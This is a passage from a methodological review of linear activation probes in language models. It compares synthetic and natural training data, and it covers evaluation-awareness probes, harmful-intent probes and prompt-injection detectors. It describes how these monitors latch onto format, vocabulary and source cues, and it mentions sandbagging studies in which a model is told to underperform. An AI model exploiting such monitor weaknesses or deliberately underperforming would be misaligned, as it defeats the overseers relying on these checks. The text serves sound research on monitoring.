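They conclude that the probe has learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and isn't exploiting spurious correlations. The baselines rule out length alone and special characters alone as explanations, but not lettered options, typical benchmark wording or a combination of such cues.

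Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer using the same prompts on which they report results. This is a limited concern because, with 400 prompts, sampling noise would raise the best score among 80 useless layers to only about 0.57.

The other probes' scores are more troubling. The probe trained on factual statements like "Cells are the complex units of life" reached 0.795, nearly as high as Simple Contrastive, although its training data doesn't mention testing. The top score, 0.829, came from the SAD probe that contrasts right with wrong answers, which had also trained on part of SAD. So a direction can score about 0.8 on this test without having anything to do with evaluation, possibly because test questions tend to have right answers while ordinary requests often don't.

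The probe's mistakes also suggest that it responds partly to format. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe mistook real users' maths questions for tests, including one that asked for the two non-repeating elements in a list of numbers.

They then applied the probe to four datasets for studying deception and found that it classified most of the prompts as test-like:

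| Dataset | Classified as test-like |
|---|---|
| AI Liar | 37% |
| Roleplaying | 81% |
| Sandbagging (deliberately failing a test) | 94% |
| Insider Trading | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models may recognise current safety evaluations as artificial. That could well be true, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. They depend on a threshold chosen on SAD, and the Insider Trading prompts are long scripted transcripts that differ from the SAD prompts in many ways.

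Heidari and colleagues matched each of their 16 training pairs in style, length and topic, and argue that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. However, a confound can also enter through the test set. Their WildChat conversations and MASK questions come from different sources, and a direction learned from matched pairs may not be orthogonal to the direction for format, so the probe could be separating the two sets partly by format. Matching the pairs makes the training cleaner but doesn't establish why the probe succeeds on unmatched data.

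### Crossing context with format

The direct way to separate two properties that usually occur together is to collect examples of all four combinations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, crossing context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or free-form).

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
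| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

DeepSeek-V3, another language model, first sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they call for. Those that fitted no benchmark stayed unchanged. The model rewrote the rest as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, under instructions to keep the original task and not to mention any evaluation.

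Devbunova matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and the ShareGPT messages by dividing the questions into 30 bins by number of characters and drawing the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts on each side. The rewritten messages remained slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

One logistic-regression probe was trained only on the two combinations that occur naturally, benchmark questions and free-form chats, and a second was trained on all four. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that each probe classified as an evaluation at layer 24.

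| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two combinations | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe followed format almost perfectly. It flagged 94.5% of the deployment messages once they were formatted like benchmark questions, and none of the free-form evaluation prompts. The results were nearly the same at other layers.

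The probe flagged almost none of the messages when they were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with their structure unchanged, so it wasn't reacting to formality. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites originally included a filled-in answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the benchmark-style rewrites.

### Why the first probe fails

It would be natural to conclude that the model represents format and doesn't represent context. That doesn't follow. Let C be +1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment, let F be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for free-form, and suppose that the model represents both, with format φ times as strong:

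h = C·v_c + φF·v_f

The two directions are at right angles and have length one. If C and F are always equal in training, the difference of means points along w = v_c + φv_f, and the score of a new prompt is

w · h = C + φ²F

With φ = 2, the four scores are:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 5 | 3 |
| Free-form | −3 | −5 |

With the threshold at zero, this probe classifies entirely by format, as Devbunova's did, even though the model also represents context. Training on equal numbers of all four combinations counterbalances format, so the score is C. Devbunova acknowledges this possibility and doesn't claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

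A second objection is that the label "deployment" records where the content came from, while the model receives only the text. When a chat message has been rewritten as a question with four lettered options, most people would take it for a test question. The 94.5% therefore shows that the probe's output changes with format, but it doesn't establish whether the model treats the format only as layout or reasonably infers from it that it is in a test.

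### Did the second probe learn context?

The second probe's good results are consistent with Devbunova's claim that it learned the underlying concept, but it could also have achieved them by recognising the prompts' sources. Across the four combinations, every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT message, and every evaluation prompt came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual. The test prompts were a random 20% from the same sources. A probe that had learned "from ShareGPT, or rewritten by DeepSeek" would therefore do just as well as one that had learned "deployment", and Fomin's results show that a source is easy to recognise.

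The MuTual score makes source recognition more plausible. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and describes this as an approximation of a conversational test. The opening line of an everyday dialogue gives a model almost no evidence that it is being tested. The probe still flagged 100% of these lines, probably because of their style, their source or their shorter length.

A fairer test would use evaluation prompts from sources that the probe hasn't seen. Devbunova ran a similar test with 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests for testing models. Both probes classified 0% of them as evaluations. This isn't conclusive, because a blunt harmful request may look like something a real user would type. But if the second probe did learn a general concept of evaluation, that concept doesn't cover these prompts.

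I would read the 7.2% differently if the probe had also worked on a new source. The study is strong evidence against probes trained to distinguish benchmarks from chats, but weak evidence that crossing format with context fixes them.

### The same prompts with other models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran Devbunova's prompts through 32 open models and scored the models' own judgements of whether each prompt was an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. Among the prompts in benchmark format, it correctly classified over 90% of the evaluation prompts but almost none of the deployment prompts.

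They also trained probes by Nguyen and colleagues' method on ten Gemma models and tested them on two datasets, SAD and Devbunova's prompts. At the best layer, the AUROC averaged 0.73 on SAD and 0.70 on Devbunova's prompts, where it ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. The probes thus did only slightly worse when format varied independently of context, perhaps because the two weren't correlated in their training pairs.

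There are two reasons for caution about the 0.70. First, a probe that mostly tracks format can still reach an AUROC of 0.75 on crossed data. In the example with φ = 2, format dominates the score, but an evaluation prompt still outscores a deployment prompt in three of the four possible comparisons. Second, the result depends on the choice of layer. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC was about 0.51 on both datasets, and the same layer was best on both in only two of the ten models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model, the best layer was 46 on one dataset and 2 on the other. Anyone using such a probe has to choose the layer beforehand.

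Another of their experiments seems to show a much stronger signal. A logistic-regression probe trained on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for the original SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions, while the model's accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the representation doesn't depend on format.

The rewrites don't test that, because each makes the same addition to evaluation and deployment prompts and leaves their original differences, including format and source, in place. One rewrite ends every prompt with a request for an answer in a fixed data format, and the others add an opening that describes the conversation as a test. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same data, which also makes it less likely that the 0.98 reflects one prominent direction for evaluation.

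Steering gives mixed evidence on whether models use these directions. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. When Nayan and colleagues steered a smaller Llama at three layers at once, its score for distinguishing evaluations from real conversations fell from 0.676 to 0.552. With a random vector of the same strength, the score was 0.685. The direction can evidently affect the model's judgement, but a direction for benchmark format might have the same effect.

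More broadly, they find that different measures of evaluation awareness barely correlate. Of 15 correlations between measures across models, only one was statistically significant. Models' scores on chat transcripts correlated at −0.18 with their scores on Devbunova's prompts and at −0.11 with their probe scores. How models rank on "evaluation awareness" in one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how they rank in another.

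### Removing the telltale words

Vocabulary is the obvious confound for probes that detect malicious requests, since such requests tend to name harmful things. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper, tested how much these probes depend on vocabulary by removing the most predictive words from the prompts. Across several models, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

With an AUROC of 0.10, the probe now ranks the edited prompts backwards. If it had only lost its information, the AUROC would be 0.5. Assuming the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the average malicious prompt scores about 1.8 standard deviations below the average benign one.

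This can happen in at least two ways. Suppose that harmful words raise a malicious prompt's score by 6 standard deviations and its other properties lower it by 2. The net gap of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998, and training may do little to correct the other weights because the words already separate the classes. Without the words, only the −2 remains, and the AUROC falls to 0.08. Alternatively, the editing may create the difference, because malicious prompts lose more of their words than benign ones and the probe may give low scores to short or broken text.

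Reversed scores can also come from how researchers build a probe. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 11 models. It notes that the direction comes from answer tokens and the test score from different tokens, and it warns against reading the sign of the average score as "more evaluation-like" or "less evaluation-like".

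Removing words often removes the intent too. "How to make a bomb" without its last word is no longer a malicious request, so even a perfect probe for harmful intent would stop flagging it. The fall from 1.0 therefore shows that the probe depends on those words, but not that it is insensitive to their meaning.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful words in prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on AdvBench and a set of ordinary instructions, correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts but only 20.6% of the altered ones, flagging about four in five of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

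Here the phrasing mattered more than the harmful words, apparently the opposite of the word-removal result. The two results are compatible if probes use whatever separates their training datasets, which may be "bomb" in one case and "how to make a" in another. Wang and colleagues' original data contained plenty of such cues, since a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on it, mostly above 95%.

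### Same words, different intent

*The Illusion of Intent* adds a test in which benign and malicious prompts share their vocabulary but differ in intent. An invented example is the pair "How do I keep someone from reading my messages?" and "How do I keep reading someone's messages?". Unlike word removal, this test leaves the intent intact, and it gives a classifier that only counts words almost no signal. A probe that ranks such pairs correctly must be using word order or meaning. In effect, the test reintroduces minimal pairs as a check on collected data.

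Standard probes did poorly on these prompts. The paper proposes training on pairs like these, which made probes substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs in a small pilot. As with Devbunova's second probe, the improvement would be more convincing if it also held on prompts from an unrelated source.

Other evidence suggests that "keyword counter" is too strong a description of these probes in general. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for harmful requests with keyword matching. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. The paper concludes that the probes only partly capture information beyond the words themselves. A false-alarm rate near that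 range would make a monitor hard to use where most requests are harmless.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found similar false alarms on professional biology questions that contain sensitive terms. It also reports that probes trained on base models reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885 on models fine-tuned to communicate in character-level ciphers. These ciphers change how words are spelled, so the probes can't be matching strings of letters. But they may still depend on vocabulary, because a model that has learned the cipher could represent the encoded form of "bomb" much as it represents the ordinary word.

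## How can two substrates be compared fairly?

A probe can score worse on a new substrate for several reasons. It may have learned a cue that the new inputs lack. The model may not represent the concept there, or not in a form that a linear probe can read. The labels may be wrong, or the researcher may have had less data. A single transfer score can't distinguish these explanations, but a fuller comparison can separate most of them:

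1. Split each substrate into a training part and a test part, keeping both members of a pair, or all passages from one document, on the same side.
2. Fix the layer, the tokens and the type of probe by a rule chosen in advance.
3. Train one probe on each substrate, with equal numbers of examples and equal shares of positives.
4. Test every probe on every substrate, including its own.
5. Calculate intervals by resampling whole pairs or whole documents.
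6. Add controls, such as a classifier that sees only the text.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Testing every probe on every substrate produces a transfer matrix, with a row for each training substrate and a column for each test substrate. The example below uses invented AUROC values.

| Trained on | Tested on synthetic pairs | Tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs | 0.99 | 0.70 |
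| Natural text | 0.90 | 0.95 |

It is tempting to read along the top row and say that the probe lost 29 points. But that compares two different test sets, and natural text may simply be harder. Reading down the right-hand column keeps the test set fixed. The 0.95 comes from refitting on natural text, and it is the own-distribution ceiling for that column. The share of the attainable gain that transfers is

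(transferred − chance) / (ceiling − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.44

A linear probe can separate the classes in natural text, but the synthetic probe misses more than half of the available gain. The researcher should look for a better direction, probably by training on more varied data, rather than conclude that the model lacks the concept. Transfer doesn't have to be symmetric, and here the natural probe gets (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.82 of the available gain on synthetic pairs.

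The share depends somewhat on the scale. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the standard result that AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) when the scores in each class follow a bell curve, where d′ is the gap between the class averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of 0.74, and 0.95 corresponds to 2.33. On that scale the synthetic probe gets only 32% of the separation. Authors should therefore report the raw scores as well as the share.

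Some researchers skip the matrix and compare the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which can be badly misleading. Across several models, layers and groups of datasets, Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while a version weighted by the covariance of the target activations explained at least 93%. The weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target inputs. Ordinary cosine similarity also counts dimensions in which those inputs hardly vary, and these make little difference to the scores. Calculating the weighted version requires a probe trained on the target, so it doesn't save any labelling. It also worked less well for difference-of-means probes.

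### When the ceiling is low

If the probe trained on natural text scored 0.72 instead of 0.95, and the transferred score stayed at 0.70, the share would be 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91. The synthetic probe would then do nearly as well as the natural-text probe, so there would be little point in looking for better synthetic data. Either this kind of probe can't read the concept well from these activations, or something is wrong with the test.

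Label noise is the first thing to rule out, because it can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose that a fraction α of the texts labelled positive are really negative, and a fraction β of those labelled negative are really positive. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes this kind of noise as mixing the two true classes. AUROC compares a random text labelled positive with a random text labelled negative:

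- If both labels are right, the positive text wins with probability A, the true AUROC.
- If both are wrong, it wins with probability 1 − A.
- If one is wrong, both texts belong to the same class and the probability is 0.5.

Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, every probe loses half its advantage over chance. A refitted probe with a true AUROC of 0.94 then scores 0.72, and a transferred probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.70. Both probes are good, and their scores are low only because of the bad labels. The share of the refitted probe's advantage that the transferred probe keeps can't be used to detect this problem, because the noise shrinks both advantages by the same factor and the share is 0.91 with or without it.

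The remedy is to have several people carefully relabel a few hundred test texts and then score the same probes again. If both AUROCs rise to about 0.9, the labels were the problem. Relabelling works whether or not the label errors within each class depend on the text, but the formula assumes they don't. Real annotators make more mistakes on subtle cases, and they may rely on the same surface cues as the probe, in which case bad labels could even raise its score.

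Even if the labels are sound, the measured ceiling may be too low. For example, a probe trained on only 200 natural texts may not find the best direction. Doubling the training set is a simple check. If the held-out score keeps rising, the probe hasn't reached the ceiling yet. The transferred probe can even score higher than an underfitted "ceiling" probe, which puts its share of the ceiling above 1. Other layers, other tokens and a nonlinear probe are also worth trying before anyone concludes that the model doesn't represent the concept.

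### A matrix from real data

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, built a matrix of this kind for the number of tokens remaining in a model's answer. Two of their seven datasets are synthetic and consist of instructions to count up or down to a given number. The other five contain ordinary questions, such as mathematics problems and trivia. The table shows part of the matrix for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The entries are average errors in tokens, so lower is better, and the baseline is the error from always guessing the target dataset's median.

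| Trained on | Counting up | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117.8 | 172.5 | 187.8 |
| Counting up | 35.1 | 228.9 | 280.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 105.0 | 121.5 | 147.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 100.4 | 133.1 | 136.7 |

Across the three models tested, probes trained on counting tasks beat the baseline on natural questions in none of 22 attempts. Probes trained on natural questions beat the baseline on counting tasks in 10 of 18 attempts, and on other natural datasets in 19 of 26.

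A probe can beat the baseline and still get little of the attainable gain. The OpenThoughts probe gets 77% of that gain on MMLU-Pro but only 21% on counting up. So the natural probes transfer well to each other's data and poorly to counting, and the counting probes don't transfer to natural questions at all.

The result is better evidence about counting than about synthetic data in general. A probe could solve the counting tasks by comparing the current number with the target number, and an ordinary answer has no such numbers to compare. The choice of metric may also matter. A counting probe that puts the moments of an answer in the right order but on the wrong scale would have a large error when measured in tokens. Klindt had this problem when moving probes between two styles of drawn images and reported correlations instead, though AUROC would also avoid it.

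A matrix should contain at least two substrates of each kind, because probes usually lose some performance between any two datasets. *TriLens* (2026) tested three hallucination detectors on every pairing of four benchmarks. Their average AUROCs were 0.91, 0.83 and 0.78 on the benchmark they were trained on, and 0.85, 0.74 and 0.68 on the others, so they kept 86%, 73% and 64% of the attainable gain over chance. If a probe trained on synthetic text keeps 70% of the gain on natural text, it may have lost no more than a probe trained on another natural dataset would.

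### Choosing the layer beforehand

A researcher who reports the best layer on the target, as Nguyen and colleagues did, has used the target's labels to choose the probe. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) avoids this by training on 70% of each source dataset, picking the layer with the best average AUROC on the remaining 30%, and using that layer for every test on the target. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a cruder rule and always takes the layer two thirds of the way through the network.

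A layer-selection rule prevents cherry-picking, but it may pick a poor layer. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on questions in which a passage contradicts what the model remembers. Yen then used the probes to detect whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had copied an altered year or restored the real one when breaking a biography into separate claims. Choosing the layer with the best held-out accuracy on the training substrate selected layer 20, where the AUROC on the new task was 0.63. The AUROC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer. These three layers would support different conclusions, so authors should publish the curve for all layers alongside the result from the rule.

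Sometimes scores on the source data are too similar across layers to guide the choice of layer. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found held-out scores near 1.0 at most layers, so they decided in advance to use the layer nearest the middle among those within 0.005 of the best score.

### Splits, sample sizes and intervals

Researchers need to keep both members of a pair together when they split the data. If one member goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the test example is a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label. Yen made this mistake in an early version of the analysis. Held-out accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 when pairs stayed together. Splitting pairs also makes held-out accuracy unreliable for choosing a layer.

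Synthetic data is easy to generate in bulk, so a fair comparison needs equal sample sizes. If one probe is trained on 10,000 synthetic pairs and another on 300 natural texts, the second might do worse only because it had less training data. For every benchmark, *U-Space* (2026) fits each method on 256 labelled responses and uses another 256 for tuning. It also reports every AUROC both as measured and after controlling for length. Samples of equal size can still differ in variety, and *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) argues that coverage is what matters for synthetic training data.

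The share of positives in the test set affects accuracy but doesn't affect AUROC on average. On a benchmark with 90% honest replies, a probe that labels every reply honest is 90% accurate. The share of positives in the training set can change the probe itself, so it should be the same for both substrates.

A confidence interval will be too narrow if the researcher treats related examples as independent. For example, if a dataset has 20 sentences from each of 50 documents, and scores for sentences from the same document correlate at 0.3, the variance of the average score is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large as it would be for independent sentences. The average of these 1,000 sentences is therefore only about as precise as the average of 150 independent ones. To account for this, the researcher can draw 50 documents at random with replacement, recalculate the AUROC on all their sentences, and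 repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs is the 95% confidence interval.

For minimal pairs, resampling the members separately usually has the opposite effect and makes the interval too wide. It ignores that the effects of the pair's shared topic and style partly cancel in the AUROC. Whole pairs should therefore stay together here too.

Researchers should evaluate the transferred and refitted probes on the same resampled draw, and calculate the share within each draw. When the ceiling is close to 0.5, the share's denominator is close to zero and its interval becomes enormous, which accurately reflects how little the data constrain the share. This resampling doesn't capture variation due to the training sample, which researchers can measure only by retraining the probes on different samples.

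### What the text alone gives away

A ceiling measures everything that separates the classes, including confounds. The usual check for confounds is to train a classifier on the text alone. One common version trains logistic regression to predict the label from TF-IDF features, which are counts of the words in each text, with less weight on words that occur in most texts.

Kale and Vishwanath used an even simpler check on probes that detect prompt injections. In the standard test, the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. They trained a classifier on only four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text lengths. In applications that were also in the training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the standard probes reached 0.97 to 1.00. A near-perfect score on this test is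 therefore no evidence that a probe detects injections.

The gap between probes and word-count classifiers is larger for some concepts than for others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier predicted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.83, while a probe transferred from another model reached 0.97, even though only the word-count classifier was trained on the target dataset. Word counts have trouble with phrases like "not bad". For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found gaps of only 0.01 to 0.03 in a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model.

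*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with a text classifier and a majority-class guess, and counts only the probe's margin over the better of the two as evidence of internal information. This is a strict standard, because text often contains legitimate evidence of the concept. A threat contains threatening words, for example, and a model that represents threats will presumably respond to them. If the text classifier matches the probe, the model may still represent the concept, but the dataset can't be used to distinguish that from a probe that only picks up on wording.

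In the invented matrix, a strong text baseline would change the estimate of what transfers. Suppose that length and format alone give an AUROC of 0.90 on the natural text, are independent of the concept, and don't affect the synthetic probe's scores. Independent cues add up in squared d′, so the concept contributes 2.33² − 1.81² = 2.15 to the refitted probe's squared d′. That is a d′ of about 1.47, or an AUROC of 0.85. The synthetic probe's share then rises from 0.44 to 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57, because part of the refitted probe's advantage came from length and format rather than the concept.

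Text baselines should be tested on the new substrate without retraining, as well as after refitting. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-count classifier on the same synthetic conversations as its probe and tested both on outside datasets, where the word-count classifier did significantly worse than the probe. This is better evidence for the probe than beating the baseline on held-out synthetic conversations would be, since both classifiers had the same chance to learn the quirks of the training set.

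### Input embeddings and untrained models

A word-count classifier can't use words that were missing from its training data. A probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before the first layer, is a stronger control because similar words tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe that learns from "bomb" may also respond to "grenade". However, the embeddings contain no context, and their average is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". If a probe at layer 20 doesn't outperform the embedding probe, the test has detected no contribution from the model's own processing. *Represented but misread* uses this control together with word counts, character sequences and 14 surface statistics.

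An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. It still mixes information from different tokens, so a probe on it can pick up some context, but none of that reflects learning from data. Transfer can reveal differences between trained and untrained models. When Klindt moved probes between the two styles of drawn images, their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other for a trained vision model, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for untrained versions.

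### Random labels and random directions

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced another control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers often used small neural networks as probes at the time, and Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. They studied parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, and created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it occurs. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

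A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better, because the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

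Later work questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task about as well as possible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell sharply when the model's weights were random, so the control score depends on the model's representation as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

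Control tasks work because words recur in the test data. For labels on whole texts, researchers usually shuffle the labels, and a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new texts. If it consistently does better, information has probably leaked from the training set into the test set. When Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the remaining-token counts for Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 66.5 tokens, close to the baseline of 70.2. The error with the true counts was 34.5 tokens.

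Scoring the test set with random directions shows whether a transferred score is surprising. Yen's transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, and probes refitted on the new task scored 0.98 to 1.00. But the test set had only 108 restored years and 62 copied ones. When Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions at that layer, the middle 95% of the AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91, so a probe could score 0.85 on this test without having learned anything relevant. Yen suggests, but didn't test, that a few high-variance directions separate such small and structured sets.

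The 0.98 is above that range, but Yen had tested 21 layers. After correction for this, only the last layer was significant, and only under two of the three ways of drawing the random directions. The refitted probes helped little in interpreting the result, because they also scored 1.00 at telling apart two versions of the biographies that differed in wording and instructions. Scores near 1.00 on every contrast, including irrelevant ones, suggest that almost anything separates these classes.

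### Crossing the confound with the label

Baselines can show that a confound is available, but not whether the probe uses it. Testing that requires inputs for which the confound would predict the wrong label, as in Devbunova's crossing of benchmark format with evaluation context. Kale and Vishwanath made two kinds of harmless input for each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, so it has the same position in the conversation. A "look-alike" has the same formatted block of text as the attack, but the block contains a harmless notice.

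The standard probes ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they detected something about the injections. But at the default threshold, they also flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11% and raised the AUROC against clean twins to 0.98. The researchers had also changed the type of classifier, so they tested its effect by training the new type on the old data. That classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 but still flagged 59% of the clean twins, so most of the reduction in false alarms came from the data.

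These figures are for applications the probes had seen in training. In new applications, the retrained probes still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probes caught 95%. The retrained probes were better at ranking those attacks against clean twins (0.85 versus 0.78), so the threshold was at least part of the problem. All of these results come from AgentDojo, a simulated set of applications, and real attackers may leave other cues.

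### Do two substrates rank things alike?

Sometimes a researcher only needs a substrate to rank the options correctly. If the same layer or type of probe scores best on synthetic pairs as on natural text, the synthetic pairs are good enough for that choice, even if every score is lower on natural text. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of options that both substrates order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

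| Probe | AUROC on synthetic pairs | AUROC on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Four probes make six pairs, and only A and B change places, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, although every score fell by more than 20 points. A tau of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed orders. With so few probes, though, a random second order would still give a tau of at least 0.67 in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 17% of the time.

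*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) applied tau to tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It ranked six types of model on 18 splits (ways of dividing a dataset into training and test examples) from four datasets. People wrote two of the datasets, and rules generated the other two.

| Splits compared | Average tau | Pairs of models ordered alike |
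|---|---|---|
| Natural with natural | 0.54 | 77% |
| Synthetic with synthetic | 0.22 | 61% |
| Natural with synthetic | 0.19 | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from tau, and chance would give 50%. Retraining on the same split with different random seeds gave an average tau of 0.76, so even 0.54 is well below what was attainable. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a tau above 0.7. Two unrelated rankings of six models would exceed 0.7 about 3% of the time, or in four or five of 153 pairs.

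The two synthetic datasets ranked models almost as differently from each other as from natural data, so "synthetic" doesn't describe a single kind of test. The comparison is also confounded by differences in task. Both human-written datasets require the model to turn a question into a database query, while SCAN, the source of eight of the ten synthetic splits, requires it to turn commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Most models also scored close to zero on several SCAN splits, where their order is probably mostly chance, although Sun and colleagues found no correlation between average performance and agreement in rankings.

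More importantly for interpretability, the study compared how well models performed tasks. It didn't compare probes, and there is no guarantee that the same figures would apply to them. Rankings based on probes give mixed results:

- *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) ranked types of probe on 12 text-classification datasets and found a consistent order on most of them.
- *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared which internal signals best predict a model's uncertainty on new benchmarks, and the order changed substantially from one model to another.
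- *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 image models by the accuracy of linear probes on blood-cell images. The median rank correlation between datasets was 0.45.

None of these compares synthetic text with natural text. The closest match outside language models is *SPBench* (2026), which compared methods for cleaning seismic recordings on synthetic and field data. Tau between the synthetic and field rankings ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across four tasks. On the task with the lowest tau, every method scored better on field data than on synthetic data, so a change in scores is a poor guide to whether the methods will keep their order.

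Two probes can both transfer well and still rank individual inputs differently. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise rhetorical questions on Twitter and on Reddit. Each probe reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other site. But when a transferred probe and a refitted one ranked the same texts, their rank correlation at deeper layers was often 0.5 or lower. The overlap between their top-scoring 20% of texts (texts on both lists divided by texts on either) was often below 0.2, compared with about 0.11 for two random lists of that size.

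Some disagreement is unavoidable when one probe is weaker. Ying and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of about 0.67 between the scores of probes with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.88, if the stronger probe is the best possible one. Yao and colleagues often found lower correlations, which may be because the probes pick out different kinds of text. On Reddit posts, the Reddit probe gave its highest scores to long arguments built around rhetorical questions, while the Twitter probe favoured short, punchy questions, including some that the annotators had labelled as sincere. A monitor that sends only its highest-scoring conversations to a human reviewer would therefore send largely different ones depending on which of these probes it used.

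## Do grammar probes agree across minimal pairs and natural sentences?

Grammar is a good subject for comparing substrates because researchers have plenty of both sentence pairs written from templates and parsed sentences from newspapers and websites. Grammar probes mostly carry over from one kind to the other. Where studies seem to disagree, they have often measured different things.

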